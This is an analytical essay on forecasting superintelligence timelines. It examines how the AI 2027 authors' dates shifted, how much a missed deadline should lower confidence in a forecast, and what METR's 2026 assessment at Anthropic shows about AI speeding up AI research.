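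Even forecasts that were clearly more accurate than other people's would not settle the argument about superintelligence. In the survey, people who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as people who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects such AI to take decades, disagree more about what test scores mean than about how quickly they will rise.

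Revenue might separate Lifland's and Newman's views better, because customers pay for useful work, not test results. So far, though, it is consistent with both. Lifland thinks its growth suggests that many businesses are adopting AI quickly. Newman considers the totals extraordinary for such a young technology, but very low for AI as capable as the test scores imply. *AI 2027* predicted $55 billion for the leading company by the end of 2026, and Anthropic passed that figure by September. This would count against critics who expect slow adoption only if they had published a figure of their own.

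## What a missed date shows

*AI 2027* puts superintelligence in December 2027. If it hasn't arrived by January 2028, critics will call the forecast a failure, and its authors will reply that they never expected that exact year. Both could be right, but how much the miss counts against the forecast depends on how likely the authors thought a miss was beforehand. The title is a misleading guide to that likelihood.

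### Why the likeliest year is probably too early

AI Futures Project states its dates both as a *mode*, the single most likely year, and as a *median*, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The median is usually later than the mode because most forecasts are *right-skewed*, meaning they have a long tail of late dates. For example, AI can't automate all white-collar work before today, but it might not do so until 2070.

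An invented forecast from April 2025 could look like this:

| 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032–34 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 18% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 12% | 19% |

The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until the middle of 2029. A forecaster with these beliefs who sets a story in 2027 because it is the most likely year will still think there is a 69% chance that the real event comes later.

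The authors' real forecasts also spread further after the median date than before it. According to Lifland and colleagues, in August 2026 Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. The first two dates are 10 months apart, and the last two are 29 months apart. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070.

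Using medians throughout a story would cause a different problem, which Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explains in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering). If research has two consecutive stages, each with a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting ten, the median finish for the first stage is year 1. Both stages are quick only 36% of the time, so the median finish for the second is year 11. A story that used those two dates would show the second stage taking ten years, although it will probably take one. Greenblatt's own medians for AI taking over most of AI research and then matching top experts at everything were about 3.5 years apart, yet he expected the second milestone to follow the first in about 1.75 years. A story written from his medians would therefore show a takeoff half as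 fast as the one he expects.

The date in *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began in January 2024. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. By then 2027 was roughly a mode instead. Lifland told AXRP that everyone on the team still saw it as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

### How the authors' dates moved

The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians. "AGI" here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The April 2026 figures for AGI are approximate, because AI Futures Project reported only that both men's medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

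| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | – | – |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
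| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. By November, after METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later in the nine months after publication. In April 2025 it was about three years away, and in January 2026 it was nearly five years away. Nine uneventful months cannot explain a change that large, so he evidently treated the events of 2025 as evidence against fast progress. Still, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both changed their forecasts far more before they wrote the story. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Kokotajlo's moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020, though the 2030 figure was for a "point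 of no return" and not for AGI itself.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project admitted that it had never made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of its forecasters had assumed no slowdown. It decided that all its dates from then on would assume development as fast as is technically feasible. If governments ordered a pause in the spring of 2027, the forecasts made since August would therefore be untested rather than wrong.

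### What the newspapers compared

When newspapers reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date, several compared the story's 2027, which was a mode, with a different kind of figure. AI Futures Project named the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. All four used the date that the group's new model produces with every input set to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of the model's simulated futures. The Washington Post also used Kokotajlo's own new median. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030. The four papers also attributed the model's date to Kokotajlo, although the group's website had calculated it from Lifland's settings. Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did, so the mix-up probably made the change in Kokotajlo's forecast look bigger.

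The reporters had some excuse, because most people who see the title *AI 2027* will assume that its authors expect the main event in 2027. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently, and it has since added a paragraph about uncertainty to the story's foreword. The same confusion could have worked in the authors' favour. If superintelligence had arrived on schedule, few headlines would have mentioned that Kokotajlo's median was one year later than the title date and Lifland's was four.

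### How far a miss should lower confidence

The likelihood ratio gives a way to work out what a passed deadline is worth. Take a reader who gives 40% credence to a fast hypothesis, on which superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and 60% to a slow one, on which the chance is 5%. The year ends and nothing has arrived. The fast hypothesis made that 50% likely and the slow one made it 95% likely, so the credence in the fast one becomes

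(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.20 / 0.77 ≈ 26%

A hit would have raised the probability of the fast hypothesis by 47 points, to 87%, whereas the miss lowers it by 14. The gain would have been larger because a hit is so unlikely under the slow hypothesis.

The result depends heavily on how confident the fast forecasters were:

| Chance of arrival by the end of 2027 on the fast hypothesis | Credence after a miss |
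|---|---|
| 90%, as a reader might guess from the title | 7% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 31%, as in the invented forecast above | 33% |

A reader who mistakes the forecast's most likely date for a nearly certain one will almost abandon the hypothesis after a miss that should have lowered its probability by seven percentage points.

Repeated misses add up, though. If the fast hypothesis gives superintelligence a fresh 50% chance of arriving in each later year and the slow one gives it 5%, each year without it multiplies the odds of the fast hypothesis by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Credence in the fast hypothesis falls from 40% to 26% after 2027, 16% after 2028, 9% after 2029 and 5% after 2030. Someone who moves the date back every January and returns to 40% is ignoring the earlier misses, even if the excuse might be reasonable in any single year.

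A forecaster can move the date back without admitting an error. In the invented forecast, 69% of the probability lies after 2027. If 2027 passes and the forecaster only deletes the years that are over, the median moves from mid-2029 to mid-2031, even though the forecaster's view of how AI works hasn't changed. A miss can also leave a forecaster less sure of the date. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the uncertainty about the Automated Coder, a reply on AI Futures Project's blog said that it usually should, but that if progress looked slow, the remaining probability would spread over more of the late years.

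### Late, or on a different route

A bus that has been twenty minutes late at each of its first five stops will probably reach the sixth about twenty minutes late. If a bus left the fifth stop on time and hasn't reached the sixth an hour later, it may have broken down.

*AI 2027* could miss its December 2027 date for superintelligence in two ways. Companies might get fewer chips than the story assumes, so that AI automates coding in March 2029 and superintelligence follows that December. The forecast would then be two years late but still right about what leads to superintelligence. Or AI might automate coding on schedule in March 2027 but speed up research only slightly, because experiments take as long as ever. Both outcomes would miss the date, but the second would be much worse for the forecast because it would contradict the claim that automated research rapidly produces better AI, which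 the fast takeoff depends on.

Kokotajlo allows for this difference when he stretches the story's remaining dates to match the pace of real events. He first checks whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely", as AI Futures Project puts it. The stretching makes sense only if events are roughly on track, and his description of the method includes no rule for deciding when they aren't.

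In early 2026, Greenblatt found that AI performance varied too much between types of task for a single delay to describe. He had expected AI to handle software tasks about four times longer than the ones in METR's tests if the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas, but the true figure seemed to be about 20 times. AIs coordinated by a program he had written did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. But when he had them improve something that experts had already optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

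Redwood Research attributes the gap to feedback. An AI can write its own tests for software and fix mistakes until the software passes, so a bad decision seldom ruins the project. Research often needs expensive experiments and good judgement to interpret the results. If that explanation is right, AI could automate coding roughly on the story's schedule but take much longer to automate the rest of research. In that case, applying one speed to the whole story would get one of the two dates badly wrong.

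The forecasters have named some possible missing causes in advance. Brendan Halstead, who works on the group's forecasts, wrote in August 2026 that AI's alignment and the reliability of its reasoning might improve more slowly than its technical skill. Those weaknesses could then become the main obstacle and slow the growth in coding uplift. Lifland worried about data, because the model assumes that the supply of good training data keeps pace with better algorithms. If either problem delays the Automated Coder, Halstead or Lifland can fairly say he warned of it.

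### "Right but early"

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who had political experts work through scenarios, also studied how experts explained their failed predictions. *Expert Political Judgment* describes seven defences. They fit a missed forecast of superintelligence without much alteration:

| Defence | What a forecaster might say in January 2028 |
|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | The forecast assumed that nobody would slow AI down, and governments did |
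| An outside shock interfered | A war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips |
| It nearly happened | One company was a single breakthrough away |
| Only the timing was off | Superintelligence is still coming, but in 2030 |
| The subject is unpredictable | Nobody can forecast technology, so the miss means little |
| It was the right mistake | A warning that came too early was better than one that came too late |
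| An unlikely outcome occurred | The forecast allowed a 30% chance of this |

Any of these could be true, but Tetlock objected that experts applied them unevenly. He had asked them beforehand how much each outcome would change their minds, and those who turned out wrong changed their minds much less than they had said they would. Experts who turned out right seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong.

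"Right but early" is the defence that *AI 2027* is most likely to need, and it is worth considering if the forecaster allowed for lateness before the deadline. Kokotajlo did so by publicly moving his median to 2028 before the story appeared, and Lifland's median was later still. They therefore can't fairly be accused of having been sure of 2027, but they are also committed to the later dates, so Kokotajlo couldn't use the same defence as easily at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2027.

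If people excuse *AI 2027* for putting an event two years too early, they should also excuse a sceptic who puts one two years too late, or else excuse neither. Todd found that when leaders of AI companies said something would happen in six months, it took between six and 18. Forecasters who expected slower progress have missed in the other direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an early 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer recalls predicting only a month earlier that the time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, when the record was about five hours.

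The defence also needs a new date, because "it is still coming" can never be proved wrong. Kokotajlo gave one each time, and his dates have moved in both directions, later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. A forecaster whose dates only ever move later should have noticed the pattern and allowed for it.

Frequent changes can still be a bad sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agreed with the direction of November's changes but complained that many forecasters were only catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier. He also wrote, "Past predictive failures are not what is important." That is mostly right for somebody deciding what to do about AI in 2027. But many readers can't assess the arguments themselves, so they have little except past forecasts for judging how much weight to give the newest date.

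Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He added that if nobody slows development and there is still nothing close to one by the end of 2028, he would find it surprising but not shocking. That would be a useful test if he turned "surprising" into a number. If he gave that outcome a 20% probability, and a rival forecast of slower progress put it at 80%, the miss would cut the odds of his view relative to the rival's to a quarter of what they were.

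### A verdict before the deadline

Waiting for the deadline is a poor way to test a warning. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Greenblatt, November 2025) tried to work out what should happen before then if the forecast was right.

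Greenblatt first made Anthropic's prediction definite by defining powerful AI as AI that can do virtually all AI research, virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely at most companies, and most other remote office jobs. He would count the prediction as false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. He also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its public summary, but in the essay cited there, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Greenblatt put Anthropic's confidence at about 50% and his own at 6%.

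Anthropic had published no suitable predictions for 2026, so he made some by compressing the events of *AI 2027* into about 60% of their original timespan. He thought reality was then about four months behind the story, and powerful AI had to arrive about six months earlier than it does in the story.

| Checkpoint | Speed of research engineers compared with no AI | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
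| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | – | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower, so that December 2026 would look like the March row. The two forecasts therefore disagreed within months. He wrote that he would raise his 6% to about 15% if AI met the June checkpoint. He also wrote that if his own forecast proved right, Anthropic should admit its mistake by the end of 2026 without waiting for July.

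He had used a checkpoint before, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025. He recalled there that very fast progress might by then have brought a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success, but it had not. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the 185 days of 2024, but without the big jump required under the fastest view.

In 2026 the error went the other way. By April Greenblatt had raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. According to Redwood Research's post, his earlier forecast had underestimated AI on easily checked work. AI's performance on such tasks had already reached his checkpoint for June, and perhaps the one for September. But he thought AI's time horizon on ordinary jobs inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's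 tests.

The evidence on engineers' speed is equally mixed. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 found an average coding uplift of 4, which would pass the June checkpoint early. Lifland and colleagues also cite a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI was multiplying the productivity of all AI research labour by 1.7. That estimate covers more than engineering, where the speed-up was presumably larger, but it is much closer to March's figure than to June's. The two sides would have had to agree on whose estimate counted before using the checkpoints to settle an argument.

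By November the evidence had moved further towards Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had written a year earlier that engineers working ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. If both figures are right, Anthropic has passed the September checkpoint of 5. But AI may also be helping in other ways, such as choosing experiments, or one of the figures may be wrong. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), which Greenblatt helped model, concludes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

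Anthropic's date may still prove too early. Of the methods that Lifland and colleagues tried, the one with the earliest date puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027, just when the squeezed timeline requires one, but most of the others give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. If AI takes over AI research in October 2027, for example, Anthropic's prediction will have failed by a few months under Greenblatt's July rule. But in November 2025 Greenblatt thought there was only about a 15% chance of that happening by the end of 2028, so the event would still be much stronger evidence for Anthropic's view of AI progress than for his.

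## Testing the forecast that AI will speed up AI research

Both the date and the fast takeoff in *AI 2027* depend on a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research and faster research produces still better AI. In April 2025 the forecasters had a model that assumed this loop, but hardly anyone had measured one. A critic criticized the model in detail within three months. Measurements took longer, and the early ones suggested that AI gave programmers little help or even slowed them down. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up progress at one leading company by more than the forecasters had thought likely.

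### The model behind the date

The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* had two parts. One extended METR's time-horizon trend until AI could do tasks long enough for it to replace a programmer. The other estimated when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, then added the time needed to close each gap between doing well on that test and doing the job.

A time horizon that doubles at a constant rate grows exponentially. Growth is *superexponential* if each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, as in Lifland's accelerating version, the time needed for all of them, however many there are, is

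4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The sum does not include the horizon that AI has at the start, so in the superexponential version, what AI can do today has little effect on the date. An AI that starts at one hour reaches a horizon of 10,000 hours in 30 months, and an AI that starts at one second gets there in 37 months. With constant doubling times, starting at one second instead of one hour would delay the date by almost four years. The superexponential date depends almost entirely on the length of the first doubling and the 10% reduction, which Lifland set by judgement.

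In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique aimed mainly at this curve. Titotal argued that neither the data nor any good theory supported it, and that one could tell six different stories about the same data points, each leading to a different future.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several points and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They apologised for sharing a graph on social media, because its curve was not typical of the model's runs in which AI automates coding by March 2027. They withdrew an argument for acceleration that relied on the difference between companies' internal and public models. They agreed that their RE-Bench forecast was inconsistent with their time-horizon forecast, and thought they should perhaps drop RE-Bench. Their labels had also misled people, because the version they called "exponential" still accelerated once AI began to help with research, and they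 had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement after fitting a curve.

They kept superexponential growth. Lifland argued that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, so the doublings should get faster at some point. He also defended overruling fitted curves, such as one for RE-Bench scores that levelled off at 0.5 even though people had already written solutions that scored 1.0. He thought a rough model was better than none and challenged critics to build a better one. An unconvinced commenter wrote that if a curve depends so heavily on numbers its authors find intuitive, they might as well draw it by hand.

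That seems a fair description of the model's value as evidence. Its authors used it to record their beliefs and check that they were consistent, but it gave outsiders few reasons to share them. Still, the critique weakened the model more than the predicted date, which could be right even if the model was flawed. The revised model gave a 25 to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland estimated that someone who was very confident that the trend would not accelerate by itself, but accepted everything else, would still get more than 10%.

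The authors continued to set important numbers by judgement. According to AI Futures Project, in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months. He may have been right to make the change, but nobody could have derived it from METR's graph.

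The model assumed the feedback loop from the start, so criticizing the curve could not show whether it was real. Testing the loop required measuring how much AI helped the people who used it.

### From a slowdown to a small speed-up

METR ran the first careful experiment in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Since the same people worked under both conditions, differences in skill between programmers could not explain the result.

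Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers thought their uplift had been 1/0.8 = 1.25, but it was 1/1.19, or about 0.84.

The slowdown result is now out of date, and it was never strong evidence about AI companies in 2027, because it came from programmers using early-2025 tools on code they knew extremely well. The programmers' mistake about their own speed has mattered more since, because most later estimates of how much AI helps come from asking people.

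When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it found that AI sped programmers up by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, but it had little confidence in the result. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and programmers who thought AI was useful were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid it. Finding people to work without AI for comparison therefore gets harder as AI becomes more helpful. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thought the true speed-up was larger, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much larger.

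So the evidence still favoured the sceptics in February 2026, when Lifland and Kokotajlo gave uplift its grade of 17%.

Staff surveys gave much higher numbers, such as the average coding uplift of 4 at Anthropic in April. METR had reason to be wary of such answers after its own trial. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Greater speed also doesn't necessarily bring an equal gain in value. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster, but may have needed only one.

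In August, Lifland and colleagues tried to get around this problem by using the growth in employees' answers instead of their level. The coding uplift that employees reported had risen from 1.25 to 4 over seven months. The part above 1, which is the help AI adds, had therefore grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because the latest model was unusually good for its date. If employees exaggerate about as much each time, the growth rate could be roughly right even though every answer is too high.

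This led to a simpler model, in which uplift minus 1 keeps doubling until uplift is high enough for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. This result is much less sensitive to guesses than the time-horizon model's was. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds under four months. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, near the top of what METR's second experiment found, adds a year.

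### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and looked at test scores, the computing power used to train models, staffing and how employees used AI. METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and did not try the unreleased models itself.

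METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate covers *well-specified* tasks, those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by reporting simply that Anthropic was developing AI "around twice as quickly".

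The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. METR made three estimates of how much faster the score has risen since October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports the first two, and Bot Mutiny reports the third:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
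| Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Most of the alternative assumptions in the second row fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic might tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

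Including unreleased models made a large difference to the evidence for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public data alone support the argument that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then continued at its old rate, but considers that argument untenable once internal models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop at its strongest.) A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could still account for part of the change.

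METR then estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the speed-up. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

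### Ahead of the story, or behind it

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress due to AI. One way to get this figure is to attribute 80% of a doubling to AI, which gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. They concluded that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

That figure depends on two estimates with wide margins. The same calculation with other values gives:

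| Total speed-up | AI responsible for 80% | AI responsible for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The story's speed-ups are for algorithms alone, 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. If algorithms account for half of all progress, the overall speed-ups are 1.25 and 2. On this rough conversion, an overall speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 would be less than two months ahead of the story, and 1.2 would be most of a year behind it. METR's result therefore makes it likely that the loop had started and that the story was roughly on schedule, but it cannot support a claim as exact as five months.

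The result was worse for the authors' revised forecast than for their story. In August, Lifland and colleagues had run their model with each forecaster's own settings. Even with Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times in November. Others had also guessed low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks the surprise was avoidable because Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 six weeks before METR reported.

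METR's report of a 1.7-fold speed-up, a 4% event under the slower August model, counts clearly against that model but does not refute it, because METR did not observe the speed-up directly and a noisy measurement can come out high by accident. Suppose such a speed-up had a 40% chance under a fast view of AI progress and a 4% chance under the August model. If the measurement were perfect, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and a reader who began with 30% credence in the fast view would rise to 81%. Now suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time when it was true and 15% of the time when it was not. The report would then be 41% likely under the fast view and 18% likely under the August model. The ratio would fall to 2.3, and the reader would end at 50%. These inputs are invented, but allowing for measurement error will always weaken the evidence in this way.

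The forecasters then had to predict from a model that had just failed. They kept only the simulated histories that matched the new speed-up, which produced their February 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Requiring the histories to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates, because it ruled out many of those in which AI's contribution was growing fastest. In most of the surviving histories, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which nobody has shown it had.

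Their other, simpler methods were to extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line, extend the trend in the staff's reports of uplift, or use a graph from Anthropic of how much research AI does at each level of automation. Most gave dates within about a year of one another, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods draw on one company's data and on METR's reading of them. If that reading is too high, several of the dates are too early. Lifland and colleagues called their search for what had gone wrong in the August model highly preliminary.

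### Was it the AI?

To double a company's overall rate of progress, AI must speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, explained why. Growth in training compute supplies part of the progress, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers are only one input to better algorithms, because they need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve 3 times as fast takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Fast progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra estimated the required uplift at roughly 10, with wide uncertainty.

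Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 12 in informal polls on the company's chat system in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but the results seemed to fit.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that they fit only because both numbers are too high. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, and had calculated that a sevenfold speed-up of researchers would be enough to explain them. He then worked out what a sevenfold speed-up would mean. He used a formula of Greenblatt's:

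software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

If AI makes labour seven times as effective, Anthropic should be willing to lose either 91% of its experimental compute (the computing power for trying out ideas) or 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either comparison.

OpenAI had asked its own researchers a question of this type. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current AI in place of GPT-5.2. By the formula, the first answer implies that AI multiplies labour by 0.7^(−0.45/0.55), or about 1.3. That would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true multiplier to be somewhat higher, but far below 7.

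The question about trade-offs is better than the emoji poll, because giving up compute is a real sacrifice and people find it hard to picture being "12 times faster". But it compared current AI with GPT-5.2, which was already some help, so 1.3 is the improvement since that model rather than the uplift over no AI. The result also came from a company other than Anthropic. It lowers the plausible range for Anthropic but doesn't show that uplift there was anywhere near as low as 1.3.

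If the researchers were not seven times faster, something else must explain the rest of the acceleration. Tadepalli suggests experimental compute, which METR had not ruled out, though it had ruled out training compute. He thinks it very likely that Anthropic gave its researchers more experimental compute, because a sensible company would do so when they can try more ideas. Twice the usual amount of experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. A week later, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) put AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Under the formula, if experimental compute rose in step with AI's contribution to labour, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

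One could argue that AI should also get credit for that compute if the company bought it only because AI had made it worth buying. For the past year, this mostly affects how the credit is divided. It matters a good deal for *AI 2027*, because the takeoff forecast assumed no new chips after AI automated coding. Without new chips, a company can double its experimental compute by taking chips from other uses, but it cannot keep doubling it every few months. The part of the speed-up that came from extra experiments would then stop growing, however good the AI became.

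Tadepalli also pointed to Google DeepMind. Six months earlier its public models had been far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and many people, including him, had stopped counting it as a leading company. By November its new Gemini models were near the top again. DeepMind's own tests of research automation gave results closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If strong internal AI mainly decided who was ahead, a company with weaker internal AI should not have caught up. This evidence is suggestive at best. DeepMind may still be behind on its internal models, as Tadepalli allows, and a company can catch up for many reasons, such as having more chips or copying what works. *AI 2027* also never has its leading company pull far ahead of China.

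Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought had partly answered these objections a few days before Tadepalli made them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, split the feedback loop into three links and asked what METR had shown about each:

- Better AI does more research labour. He now thinks this link much stronger than he did.
- More labour produces more research overall, even with the same compute. METR's result counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without more chips. It does not test the moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times the current pace.
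- More research produces better AI. He thinks this link a bit stronger, because some of the acceleration came from progress simply being easier than people thought.

Davidson argues that the less sceptics think AI contributed to the speed-up, the more they must conclude that ordinary research effort produces more progress than anyone expected, which would also make a later runaway loop more likely. He acknowledges one exception, which is that non-AI inputs such as hiring or experimental compute might have grown unusually fast. Tadepalli's case depends on this exception. Comparing the growth of Anthropic's experimental compute with the earlier trend would do much to settle who is right, but Anthropic would need to provide the figure.

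Another objection, whose facts the two sides hardly dispute, is that METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, not whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. That would be the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. People who expect slow progress often locate the obstacle there, because learning other jobs may require data that only the outside world can supply. Tadepalli finds such an obstacle plausible but is undecided. METR's report gives people who already believe in it no reason to change their minds. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028, and much of that estimate comes from their model of the step from AI research to other work, which METR's visit to Anthropic did not test.

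### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said this was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that it had accepted redactions and to identify which conclusions depended on them.

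The disputed parts of METR's analysis are missing. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the current acceleration, according to Cotra, and its analysis of specific bottlenecks, according to Davidson. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check the evidence for that conclusion either. They can examine the index scores, which on their own are consistent with any value from 1.1 to 2.9.

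Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its safety policy on scaling, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of its conclusions: "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." His reason for secrecy is serious, because if the removed pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could cause the acceleration that worries people. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

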